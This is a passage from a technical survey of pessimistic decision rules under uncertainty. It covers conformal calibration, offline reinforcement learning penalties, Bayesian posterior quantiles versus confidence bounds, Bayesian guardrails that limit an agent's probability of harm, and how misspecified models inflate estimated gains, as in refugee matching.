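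$$\ell_{\text{in}}+\delta\,\max(\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}},\,0).$$

The worst distribution puts probability 1−δ on the worst outcome inside the set and δ on the worst one outside.

They test a version of the X-ray problem in which the losses from severe mistakes are ten times as large. If the set contains only "normal", taking no action has a loss of 0 inside the set and up to 100 outside it. Ordering tests has a loss of 6 inside the set and at most 3 outside it. The worst expected loss is 100δ for taking no action and 6 for ordering tests, so the clinic should order tests whenever δ is above 0.06. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, the clinic would take no action at any δ.

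In experiments with these higher costs, the ordinary rule's losses rose sharply as δ increased. The rule that counts outside losses had stable losses and made almost no critical mistakes. With the original costs, it also made fewer critical mistakes than the ordinary rule, but its average loss was slightly higher.

The formula also helps choose δ, because a smaller δ makes misses rarer but enlarges the set. Suppose that in every case the largest loss inside the set is 2 at δ = 0.10, 3 at δ = 0.05 and 6 at δ = 0.01. The best δ then depends on the largest loss outside the set.

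| Worst loss outside the set | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 51.8 | 27.9 | 10.9 | 0.01 |

Like the adoption bound, the formula needs a limit on the loss. An analyst can also choose δ by comparing the decisions that different levels produce on held-out data. The final calibration should then use fresh records, because choosing it by its results on the calibration data can invalidate the guarantee.

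### Conformal sets in robust optimization

Johnstone and Cox use conformal prediction to set the size of an uncertainty set for several unknown costs at once. The set is an ellipsoid around the average costs, and its shape reflects their variances and correlations. The traditional radius assumes normally distributed costs, and for 95% coverage it is 2.4 standard deviations with two costs and 4.3 with ten. The conformal radius is the corrected quantile of the distances between held-out cost vectors and the average, so it doesn't require normality.

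In simulated problems with two and ten costs, using normal and heavier-tailed data, the conformal sets had coverage much closer to the target than the traditional sets did. But decisions based on the two kinds of set performed similarly, as measured by a high quantile of cost on new data. When the costs were independent, ignoring uncertainty altogether did better than either.

One likely reason is that the set covers the whole cost vector, which is more than a single decision needs. With ten normal costs, bounding the total cost of one fixed decision takes a margin of 1.6 standard deviations, while covering the whole vector takes 4.3. Conformal radii also don't shrink to zero with more data, because future costs remain uncertain.

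### UNIQ and the penalty of an offline learner

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal calibration to adjust pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of each state with a lopsided form of regression. A parameter τ sets the tilt: 0.5 gives the average value of the recorded actions, and values near 1 give roughly the value of the best ones. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, while UNIQ lowers it where data seem scarce:

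1. Hold out 20% of the recorded transitions and train several value networks on the rest.
2. Score each held-out transition by the gap between the networks' value for the state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Take the corrected 90% quantile of these scores, $\hat q$, and recompute it every 5,000 training steps.
4. In each state, divide the networks' disagreement $\sigma(s)$ by $\hat q$. The larger the ratio, the lower τ.
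5. Subtract $\kappa\,\sigma(s)$ from the values of next states, where κ is a penalty multiplier.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine datasets from simulated robots, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL. EDAC, which uses a large ensemble, averaged 92.9 but needs about ten times as much memory by Upadhyay's estimate.

The conformal guarantee covers the scores of recorded transitions, not the errors in the estimated values. Dividing by $\hat q$ puts disagreement on a common scale across tasks, but the penalty in the last step doesn't contain $\hat q$. The most influential setting, κ, is still tuned. Upadhyay sets it to 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven. On one dataset, raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 58.1 to 13.7.

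Upadhyay reports that removing the calibration reduced the score on that dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but the comparison also changed κ from 0 to 1. With κ = 1 in both versions, the score was 13.7 with calibration and 16.1 without. Over four datasets, calibration raised the average from 45.2 to 48.0 at κ = 1. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs with apparently identical settings differed by 7.8 points on one dataset, so a gain of 2.8 could easily be chance.

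Exchangeability also fails once the learned policy acts. A random split makes held-out transitions exchangeable with other recorded ones, but the policy may visit different states, as Upadhyay acknowledges. Suppose a 95% set always fails in states that make up 2% of the records. If the learned policy spends half its time in those states, coverage falls to about 48%.

### Reweighting the calibration data

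If the analyst knows how the mix of cases will change, weighting the scores can restore the guarantee. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors developed a method that weights each score by how much more or less common that kind of case will become. The threshold is the smallest score for which the scores up to and including it carry at least 1−δ of the total weight, counting the new case's own weight in the total.

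Suppose the shop's two largest errors, 24 and 41, came from holidays, and holidays will become three times as common relative to ordinary days. Each holiday gets a weight of 3 and each ordinary day a weight of 1. For a new ordinary day, the total weight including that day is 24. The scores at or below the threshold must have at least 90% of that weight, or 21.6, so the threshold rises from 24 to 41. For a new holiday, the total weight is 26, and all 19 scores together have a weight of only 23, less than the required 23.4. The set must then include every outcome, because two holidays are too few to support a 90% claim.

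The weights must be known or well estimated, and the records must include every kind of case that will occur. The relationship between features and outcomes must also stay the same, so a change in how customers behave on holidays would break the guarantee. For a single choice by a known policy, the weights are the importance weights of off-policy evaluation. For a policy that acts over many steps, they also depend on how often the policy reaches each state, which is much harder to estimate.

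*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that conformal sets can be valid for any policy fixed in advance, but using them to choose a policy from the same data voids the guarantee. The proposed method limits how much more likely any action can be under a new policy than under one known to be safe. It begins with a cautious limit and loosens it, stopping before the weighted estimate of risk exceeds the user's tolerance. The method's guarantee requires a bounded loss, a stable calibration procedure and an environment that doesn't change.

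Repeated updates are harder still. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that policies trained on their own results produce records that depend on one another, and that importance ratios alone don't correct for this dependence. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead enlarges the set at each update by the largest increase in scores that the policy change could cause. This requires a known limit on how strongly the environment reacts to the policy.

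### Adjusting the threshold online

When outcomes arrive after each decision, the analyst can correct the coverage without knowing what has changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this in 2021, using a working value of δ that rises or falls after each outcome. Upadhyay describes a version that moves the threshold $q_t$ directly:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(m_t-\delta),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. Each miss raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\delta)$, and each success lowers it by $\eta\delta$. Adding up $T$ rounds gives

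$$\text{share of misses}=\delta+\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the scores lie between 0 and $B$ and the threshold starts in that range, it always stays within $B+\eta$ of its starting value. The share of misses therefore approaches δ for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose. With scores up to 100, η = 5 and δ = 0.10, the share of misses after 1,000 rounds is between 7.9% and 12.1%.

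This does not require exchangeability, but it requires prompt feedback and many similar decisions. The guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, so the misses could all come in the week after a sudden change. For a single decision made from old records, no later outcomes arrive in time to correct the threshold.

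## Posterior quantiles compared with confidence bounds

A Bayesian analyst can instead use a posterior quantile as a low estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true values, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The posterior quantile at level δ is the number that the true value falls below with posterior probability δ. This probability is over possible true values given the observed data, while the probability attached to a lower confidence bound is over repeated samples of the data with the true value fixed.

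Let $L(D)$ be the low estimate from dataset $D$, and let $V_\theta$ be an option's value if the true state of the world is θ. The two promises are

$$\text{confidence bound: } P\big(L(D)\le V_\theta\mid\theta\big)\ge1-\delta\ \text{ for every }\theta,$$

$$\text{posterior quantile: } P\big(L(D)\le V_\theta\mid D\big)\ge1-\delta\ \text{ for every }D.$$

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that a confidence bound treats the data as random, while a posterior quantile treats the true model as random. A confidence bound must hold for every possible true model, averaged over the datasets that model could produce. A posterior quantile must hold for the observed dataset, averaged over the models that the prior allows.

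If true values came from the prior, posterior quantiles would also fail with overall frequency δ. For a particular true value, though, they can fail much more often. Suppose the prior for a success rate is uniform between 0 and 1, and none of 100 trials succeeds. The 5% posterior quantile is then 0.0005. Any success would raise it, so this is the lowest value the method can give after 100 trials. If the true rate is 0.0001, the quantile is too high every time. The uniform prior gives rates below 0.0005 a probability of only 0.05%, so these failures hardly affect the overall frequency.

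### The running example with uniform priors

Suppose each trial of options A and B either succeeds or fails, and A succeeded in 70 of 100 trials and B in 248 of 400. With a uniform prior, the posterior after $s$ successes in $n$ trials is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$. Its 1% quantile is 0.586 for A and 0.562 for B, so A is the better choice by this measure. B was the better choice in the first section, where the lower bounds from Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.01 were 0.537 for A and 0.539 for B.

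Part of the disagreement arises because the first section split δ between the two ends of each interval, so each lower bound had a failure probability of only 0.5%. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the prior. These two effects can be separated with an exact binomial bound, which is a valid confidence bound that needs no prior. It is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ.

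| Method | A at 1% | B at 1% | A at 0.5% | B at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.548 | 0.544 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.582 | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.555 |
| Posterior with uniform prior | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.556 |

At the 1% level, A's posterior quantile is 0.038 higher than its Hoeffding bound. The looseness of Hoeffding's inequality accounts for 0.034 of this difference and the prior for 0.004. A frequentist using a sharper inequality would also pick A, so the choice between A and B depends little on whether one is Bayesian or frequentist. When δ is below about 0.0006, B has the higher posterior quantile.

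The prior has little effect here. The exact bound for 70 successes in 100 trials equals the uniform-prior quantile for 69 successes in 99, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success.

### The case against each

One extra success matters a lot when there are only two trials. The next table gives lower values at the 5% level for an option that succeeded both times.

| Method | Lower value |
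|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 0.13 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.22 |
| Posterior with uniform prior | 0.37 |
| Posterior with a sceptical prior (Beta with parameters 1 and 9, mean 10%) | 0.08 |

The most serious objection to posterior quantiles is that they depend mostly on the prior when an option has little data, which is when pessimism matters most. A strong prior can also reverse the choice between A and B. If the analyst expects success rates near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 1% quantiles are 0.52 for A and 0.54 for B.

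Posterior quantiles, like shrinkage estimates, need no correction for the number of options searched, because they condition on the data and the data determine the choice. But in both cases this relies on the prior. Suppose 100 options are equally good and the analyst gives each an independent uniform prior. The 5% quantile is then close to an ordinary 95% lower confidence bound, which for the best-looking option is nearly always above the true value. This happens because the prior spreads the true values evenly from 0 to 1, when they are all the same.

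Bayesians object that confidence bounds depend on data nobody saw. If A's trials ended because the results looked good, the bound at δ = 0.05 has to drop from 0.564 to 0.548, although the 100 results are the same and the posterior doesn't change. A confidence bound can also be valid but absurd for the data in hand, like the certificate based on a twenty-sided die. And because it has to hold in every world, it has to be pessimistic enough for worlds that the analyst may have good reason to dismiss.

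The frequentist reply about stopping is strong. Someone who keeps running trials until the 5% posterior quantile exceeds 0.5 will eventually succeed even if the true rate is exactly 0.5, because of the law of the iterated logarithm. A Bayesian with a uniform prior can answer that a rate of exactly 0.5 has probability zero, but that does little to help a regulator judging evidence from a company that wants approval and chose when to stop. The posterior quantile seems more useful for an analyst who controls the data collection and has a prior based on many similar options.

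### The percentile criterion

In sequential problems, the uncertainty concerns the transition probabilities between states. Let $\rho(\pi,P)$ be the expected return of policy π if these probabilities are $P$, and let $\tilde P$ be a random draw from the posterior. The percentile criterion selects a policy and a guarantee $y$ together:

$$\max_\pi\ \max\big\{y:\ P\big(\rho(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\mid D\big)\ge1-\delta\big\}.$$

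*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) credits the percentile criterion to Erick Delage and Shie Mannor. The criterion maximizes the median return when δ = 0.5, and practitioners commonly use δ = 0.05.

Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually replace it with a worst case over an ambiguity set. A Bayesian version has four steps:

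1. Draw many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior.
2. For each state and action, measure how far each draw is from the posterior mean.
3. Set the radius so that a ball around the mean contains a share $1-\delta/(SA)$ of the draws, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.
4. Find the policy with the best worst case when every state and action can have its own worst distribution.

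The balls are credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence regions. By the union bound, all of them contain the truth with posterior probability at least 1−δ, so the worst-case return is a valid guarantee.

A frequentist can build similar balls without a prior. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, Petrik and Russell give the radius as

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

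where $n$ is the number of records for the state and action. With 50 states, five actions, 100 records and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.93. The worst case can then move 46% of the probability to the worst next state. Reducing this to 10% would take about 2,200 records for every state and action.

Behzadian and colleagues compare both kinds of ball on five standard problems at δ = 0.05. They also reshape the balls to be narrow in the directions that most affect the estimated value. The table shows how far each guarantee falls short of the return under the posterior mean, as a fraction of that return's size.

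| Problem | Bayesian ball | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist ball | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (crossing a river) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian guarantees are better in every row, though sometimes only slightly. But they hold only on average over the prior, not in every world. Reshaping the Bayesian balls often helped more than switching from frequentist to Bayesian balls of the ordinary shape.

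### Why credible regions are too large

Like other ambiguity sets built to contain the whole true distribution, the Bayesian balls are more conservative than necessary, because the percentile criterion needs a bound only for the policy the analyst will use, not for every policy at once. Petrik and Russell add that, for a Bayesian, the computed values are fixed once the data are known, so the set doesn't have to allow for values that vary with the unknown truth.

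RSVF starts a list with one guess at the future values and builds an ambiguity set just large enough to give a safe bound for that guess. It solves the problem with that set, adds the resulting values to the list, and repeats until the bound is safe for the final policy. The loop may never finish, in which case the analyst can use credible regions instead.

A 95% guarantee should fail about 5% of the time. In a test with a single uncertain transition to five states, RSVF's guarantee failed at about that rate, while the guarantees from credible regions and from Hoeffding's inequality never failed in 200 simulated datasets. In full sequential problems, RSVF's guarantee never failed either, so it was still too cautious there.

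Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the excess grows. In large samples, a credible region is too large in at least one direction by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where α is the failure probability for one state and action, and $\chi^2_{S-1,1-\alpha}$ is a quantile of the chi-square distribution. At α = 0.05 the factor is 2.5 with ten possible next states and 5 with fifty, the same as for the chi-square balls described earlier.

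One example from Lobo and colleagues has a single decision and three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution (which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes) with parameters 10, 10 and 1. At δ = 0.2, the worst-case return over the credible region is 0.025. The posterior quantile of the return is much higher. They report 0.17, but a direct calculation gives 0.15, because the probability of the −1 outcome is below 0.077 in 80% of the posterior.

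Their remedy is to take the quantile inside each Bellman update:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ Q_\alpha\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\tilde p_{s,a}^{\top}v\big].$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the α quantile over posterior draws of the next-state probabilities $\tilde p_{s,a}$, and $v$ contains the values of all states. The method does not need a ball. To guarantee the values of all $S$ states at once, α must be δ/$S$, so the method is still conservative when there are many states.

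At δ = 0.05, the method raised the 5% quantile of the return in an inventory problem to 458, from 370 with ordinary credible regions. In RiverSwim, which has only five states, the quantile rose from 67.3 to 68.5. Lobo and colleagues measured these quantiles on models drawn from the same posterior used for training, so the results show that the method solves the percentile criterion better, but they don't test whether the prior was reasonable.

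### Averaging over the posterior instead

A Bayesian who cares only about expected return maximizes the posterior average rather than a low quantile, and several recent papers argue that offline reinforcement learning should do the same. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this approach treats an untried action as uncertain instead of assuming it is bad, as a penalty does.

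*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a two-option bandit. The records contain only one option, which succeeds half the time, and the agent then makes 100 choices. An agent with a large enough penalty never tries the other option, while the Bayesian agent tries it for a while and keeps whichever seems better. Trying it loses a little reward if the new option is worse and gains a lot if it is better. If the unknown success rate were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that could identify the better option at once would have an average success rate of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

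The full method, NEUBAY, performed about as well overall as leading conservative methods on 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data. It still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a simulated trajectory, but not to reduce the reward. The advantage in the bandit depends on feedback during use. In a one-time decision, the Bayesian average can still favour an uncertain option, but there is no later chance to correct a mistake.

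The label "pessimism-free" can be misleading. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* for a method that subtracts no uncertainty penalty but still penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. The method also weights its models by their agreement with the current value estimates, so its "posterior" isn't an ordinary summary of the data.

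Other Bayesian work leaves pessimism adjustable. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), the agent draws $N$ models, keeps the $k$ that predict the lowest values, and gives the lowest of these the most weight. A larger $k$ makes the estimates less pessimistic. The ratio $k/N$ resembles a failure probability, but it is a fraction of trained networks, and nobody has shown that those networks represent the uncertainty accurately.

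### An agent that respects precedent

Two theoretical proposals use posteriors to prevent serious harm, and both rely on Ville's inequality. If the true theory of the world has prior weight $w$, the inequality implies that the probability of its posterior weight ever falling below δ$w$ is at most δ. Misleading data can therefore make the true theory look less plausible for a while, but rarely much less plausible than it did at the start.

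*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that learns while it acts and can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. At each step, the agent selects world models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

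To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Now take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world until $E$ occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Call its prior weight $w_E$. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem implies that

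$$P(\text{the agent ever causes }E\text{ for the first time})\le\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Until $E$ happens, this model makes the same predictions as the truth, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed and the model's weight rarely falls far. As long as that weight exceeds 1−β, the agent must keep the model. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The designers never have to describe $E$, but a program must be able to recognize it within the computing limits that define the agent's models.

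The bound is only useful if β is extremely close to 1. If $w_E$ is one in a million, limiting the probability to 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the bound is below 1 only if $w_E$ is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of mentor-led actions can raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over. But this doesn't change the ratio between the weights of the true model and the one that predicts disaster, because both fit the mentor's history equally well.

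The agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes, and exact calculation is intractable except with very simple models. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and beneficial novelty, so a very pessimistic agent would avoid being the first to do something useful.

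### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a check that blocks another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They rank theories by posterior weight and keep theory $i$ if

$$w_i\ge\alpha\sum_{j\le i}w_j,$$

where the sum covers theory $i$ and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ,

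$$P(\text{harm under the true theory})\le\max_{i\ \text{kept}}P(\text{harm under theory }i)$$

at every time and for every action. The reason is that the truth's posterior weight stays above α and the sum can't exceed 1, so the truth is always among the theories the guardrail keeps. The data don't have to be independent.

A simpler version of the bound multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With δ = 0.05 and 1,024 theories of equal prior weight, this division multiplies the largest product by 20,480, so the bound usually exceeds 1. In the sharper version, the same numbers require an α below 0.00005, which keeps even very implausible theories.

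Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated bandit with ten options and 1,024 theories of their rewards. A reward above a threshold set off an explosion and ended the episode. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, while with α near 1 it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the simpler method of averaging the probability of harm over the whole posterior.

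Bengio and colleagues also measure how often the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large α, this happens much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate comes from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gives an estimate that is too low.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't control the total risk when decisions are repeated. If an episode has 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of causing harm, harm would occur in about 93% of episodes.

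More data won't necessarily make such a guardrail less cautious, because a theory that predicts harm from an untried action can fit any number of records of other actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are safe. Designers also can't calculate a safe α from the data, because it depends on the prior weight of a theory they can't identify, and no positive α is small enough if that weight is zero.

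## When the model is wrong

A lower confidence bound allows for random error, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the model behind an estimate is wrong, the estimate also has an error that more data don't reduce, and the bound converges to the wrong number.

Suppose a clinic scores each patient's result between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. One patient in ten stops coming and leaves no score, and these patients average 0.5 less than the others. The clinic treats the recorded scores as typical of everyone, so its estimate is too high by 0.05. The usual one-sided 95% bound subtracts 1.64 standard errors. With normal errors, the chance that it lies below the true average is

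$$\Phi\left(1.64-\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard error}}\right).$$

| Recorded patients | Standard error | Average bound minus true value | Chance that the 95% bound holds | Chance that a one-in-a-million bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | −0.032 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.025 | +0.009 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | +0.024 | 6% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | +0.042 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

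Choosing a tiny failure probability only postpones the problem. As the sample grows, any fixed multiple of the standard error eventually falls below the bias, which stays at 0.05.

Economists face the same difficulty when they fix some parameters of a model at values taken from elsewhere and estimate the rest. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) compares ways to choose which parameters to fix when the fixed values may be off by 10% or 15%. The choice matters more in large samples, because sampling error is small but the bias from the fixed values remains.

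### How pessimism can favour a biased estimate

Option A has averaged 0.70 over 100 trials. Suppose option B has averaged 0.62 over 40,000 trials instead of 400. At δ = 0.05, B's lower bound rises from 0.552 to 0.613, above A's 0.564, so the LCB rule now picks B. If B's records overstate its value by 0.05, B is really worth about 0.57 and its lower bound is almost certainly too high. The rule picks B because the extra trials made its estimate more precise, but they did not remove the bias.

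The earlier proof for the LCB rule shows how bias enters the regret. Let $e_i$ be the upward bias of option $i$, and suppose every interval contains its option's true value plus that bias. The chosen option $c$ is then worth at least its lower bound minus $e_c$, and the remaining steps give

$$\mu_*-\mu_c\le 2b_*+e_c-e_*.$$

The half-width $b_*$ shrinks with more data, but the difference between the biases doesn't. If every option has the same bias, the difference is zero and the choice is unaffected, though the guaranteed value is still too high.

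### Posteriors when every model is false

A Bayesian posterior has the same problem. Each record multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of that record's probabilities under the two models. Even if neither model is true, the odds move in the long run towards the model with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

Suppose an option succeeds 65% of the time, but the analyst considers only two possible rates, 50% and 70%. The 70% rate is closer to the truth, and each record multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.04 on average. After 1,000 records, the typical odds are about $10^{17}$ to 1. The 5% and one-in-a-million posterior quantiles are then both 0.70, although the true rate is 0.65.

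In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) suggest that an analyst who believes no model is true can read each prior weight as the probability that the model is the best fit among those on the list. On that reading, the posterior in the example is right, because 70% is the better fit, but it is still a poor guide to the option's value.

Including more models would fix this example, since a uniform prior over all success rates includes 65%, but it would not help the clinic, where a model that fits the recorded scores perfectly still leaves out one patient in ten.

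### Valuing a policy with a model's predictions

Researchers who learn a policy from old records often use a model to predict what would have happened under that policy. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked for this practice in ten years of *Management Science*. They used a language model to screen 875 abstracts, then read the 111 papers that seemed relevant.

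Of the 55 qualifying papers, all but two used a model's predictions to value their policies, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy. The most common defence, offered in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate. Nineteen papers, including some of those 25, pointed to stable results across resampled data. Nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the search for a policy. Three papers took a worst case over a ball around the parameter estimates, which protects against sampling error only if the form of the model is right.

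When the optimizer's curse, or winner's curse, comes from random noise, as it usually does, a fresh sample removes it. Bastani and colleagues show that a fresh sample is not enough when the predictions are biased. The expected estimate equals the new policy's true value plus the model's average error on the actions that policy takes. Ordinary accuracy checks measure the model's error on the recorded actions, and that error may be very different.

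### Two accurate models with false gains

In the first example, the analyst fits the wrong kind of curve. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. Patients receive random doses, there is no noise, and the dataset is unlimited. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.995.

The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. It also implies that the maximum dose is best, predicting a benefit of 0.995 when the true benefit is zero. Splitting the sample changes nothing, because both halves produce the same line. The estimated slope has no sampling error, so the lower confidence bound is also 0.995.

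Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one variable. With many variables, rare combinations of values are far more numerous, and a model can be badly wrong on them without losing much overall accuracy.

In the second example, the model includes the truth. An agency can send refugees to a city or a small town, and nearly everyone in the records went to the city. In either place, a person's outcome is $bx$ plus noise, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero and $b$ is positive. The model allows for an effect of $x$ in both places and an additional effect of $x$ in the city.

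Data from the city reveal only the sum of the two effects, which is $b$. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep estimates stable, gives each effect about half of the sum. The predictions are then right for the city, but for the town they are $bx/2$ instead of $bx$. People with a negative $x$ therefore seem to do better in the town, and the policy sends them there. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the predicted average gain is

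$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.2\,b,$$

and the true gain is zero. Separate samples give nearly the same coefficients, so an independent evaluation model repeats the error. With a fixed share of refugees in the town, enough data would eventually remove the bias. The proof keeps it alive by making the town rarer as the dataset grows.

A good penalty for sampling error would help in the second example but not in the first. The self-normalized bound for linear bandits makes the penalty large for the rarely used town, and it includes a term, $\sqrt\kappa\,S$, that covers the bias from penalizing coefficients. This term requires a known upper limit $S$ on the size of the true coefficients. In the dose example, every dose has plenty of records, and the bound holds only if the straight line is correct.

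### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues also simulate refugee resettlement, a real use of these methods. Agencies in the United States assign refugees to places with limited capacity, and in 2018 Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed an algorithm that uses predicted employment to improve the assignments. The simulation copies the main features of that setting, with 43 places, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to assign.

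Each simulated refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a place effect. When every place is full, the total of both effects is the same under any assignment, so no algorithm can raise expected employment. Yet the 2018 paper's method, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains from such algorithms range from 22% to 75%.

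Part of the false gain is the ordinary optimizer's curse, since the same model was used to choose and value the assignments. Valuing them with models trained on bootstrap samples reduced the false gain for boosted trees, but it was still large. Two other kinds of model had moderate biases, and the bootstrap removed most of the bias for one and none for the other. Bastani and colleagues warn that either can do worse under different settings. The simulation doesn't include a completely separate evaluation sample, so the argument against sample splitting depends on the two constructed examples.

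The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, but Bastani and colleagues point out that this does not show the real algorithm was useless.

### The reply

Bansak's team received the criticism before it was released and responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They valued the assignments with importance weights, which use only refugees whom the agency had sent to the place that the algorithm recommends. They also used doubly robust estimates, which combine the weights with predictions. The table gives gains in percentage points over actual employment rates of about 34%, with 95% intervals in brackets.

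| Estimate | Original data and models | All of 2016, new models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Weighted outcomes only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, alternative weights | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

In ten analyses with different choices of data, weights and assignment method, the estimates from weighted outcomes ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of the ten intervals included zero. The model's predictions were not consistently higher than the other estimates.

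Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. The evidence favours a real gain, but the intervals are too wide to distinguish 13 points from 5. An agency that required a lower bound above zero would adopt the algorithm under some of these estimates and reject it under others.

They suggest that their models may even have understated the gain, because pulling predictions towards the average flattens real differences between places. In the city and town example, a similar technique created a difference that didn't exist. The direction of the bias depends on what the technique pulls the estimates towards, so an analyst can't assume that a heavily regularized model is cautious.

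### What model-free estimates require

Importance weighting works without the outcome model, but it requires known, positive assignment probabilities and records that weren't used to learn the policy. Here it also assumes that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's employment, which could be false if the algorithm sends many people with similar skills to the same town.

A model-free estimate is less precise because it uses only the refugees whose new assignment matches their old one. If the 43 places were equally large, that would be only about 23 of 1,000 refugees, and an employment rate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous because they are large enough for a model to look accurate but too small for a model-free estimate to reveal its errors.

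Doubly robust estimates can reduce the noise, but if the analyst has to estimate the assignment probabilities, either those probabilities or the outcome model must be right.

### Adding a term for model error

If model-free estimates are too noisy or impossible, an analyst can subtract an allowance for model error as well as the usual penalty:

$$\hat\mu_i-t\,s_i-\varepsilon_i.$$

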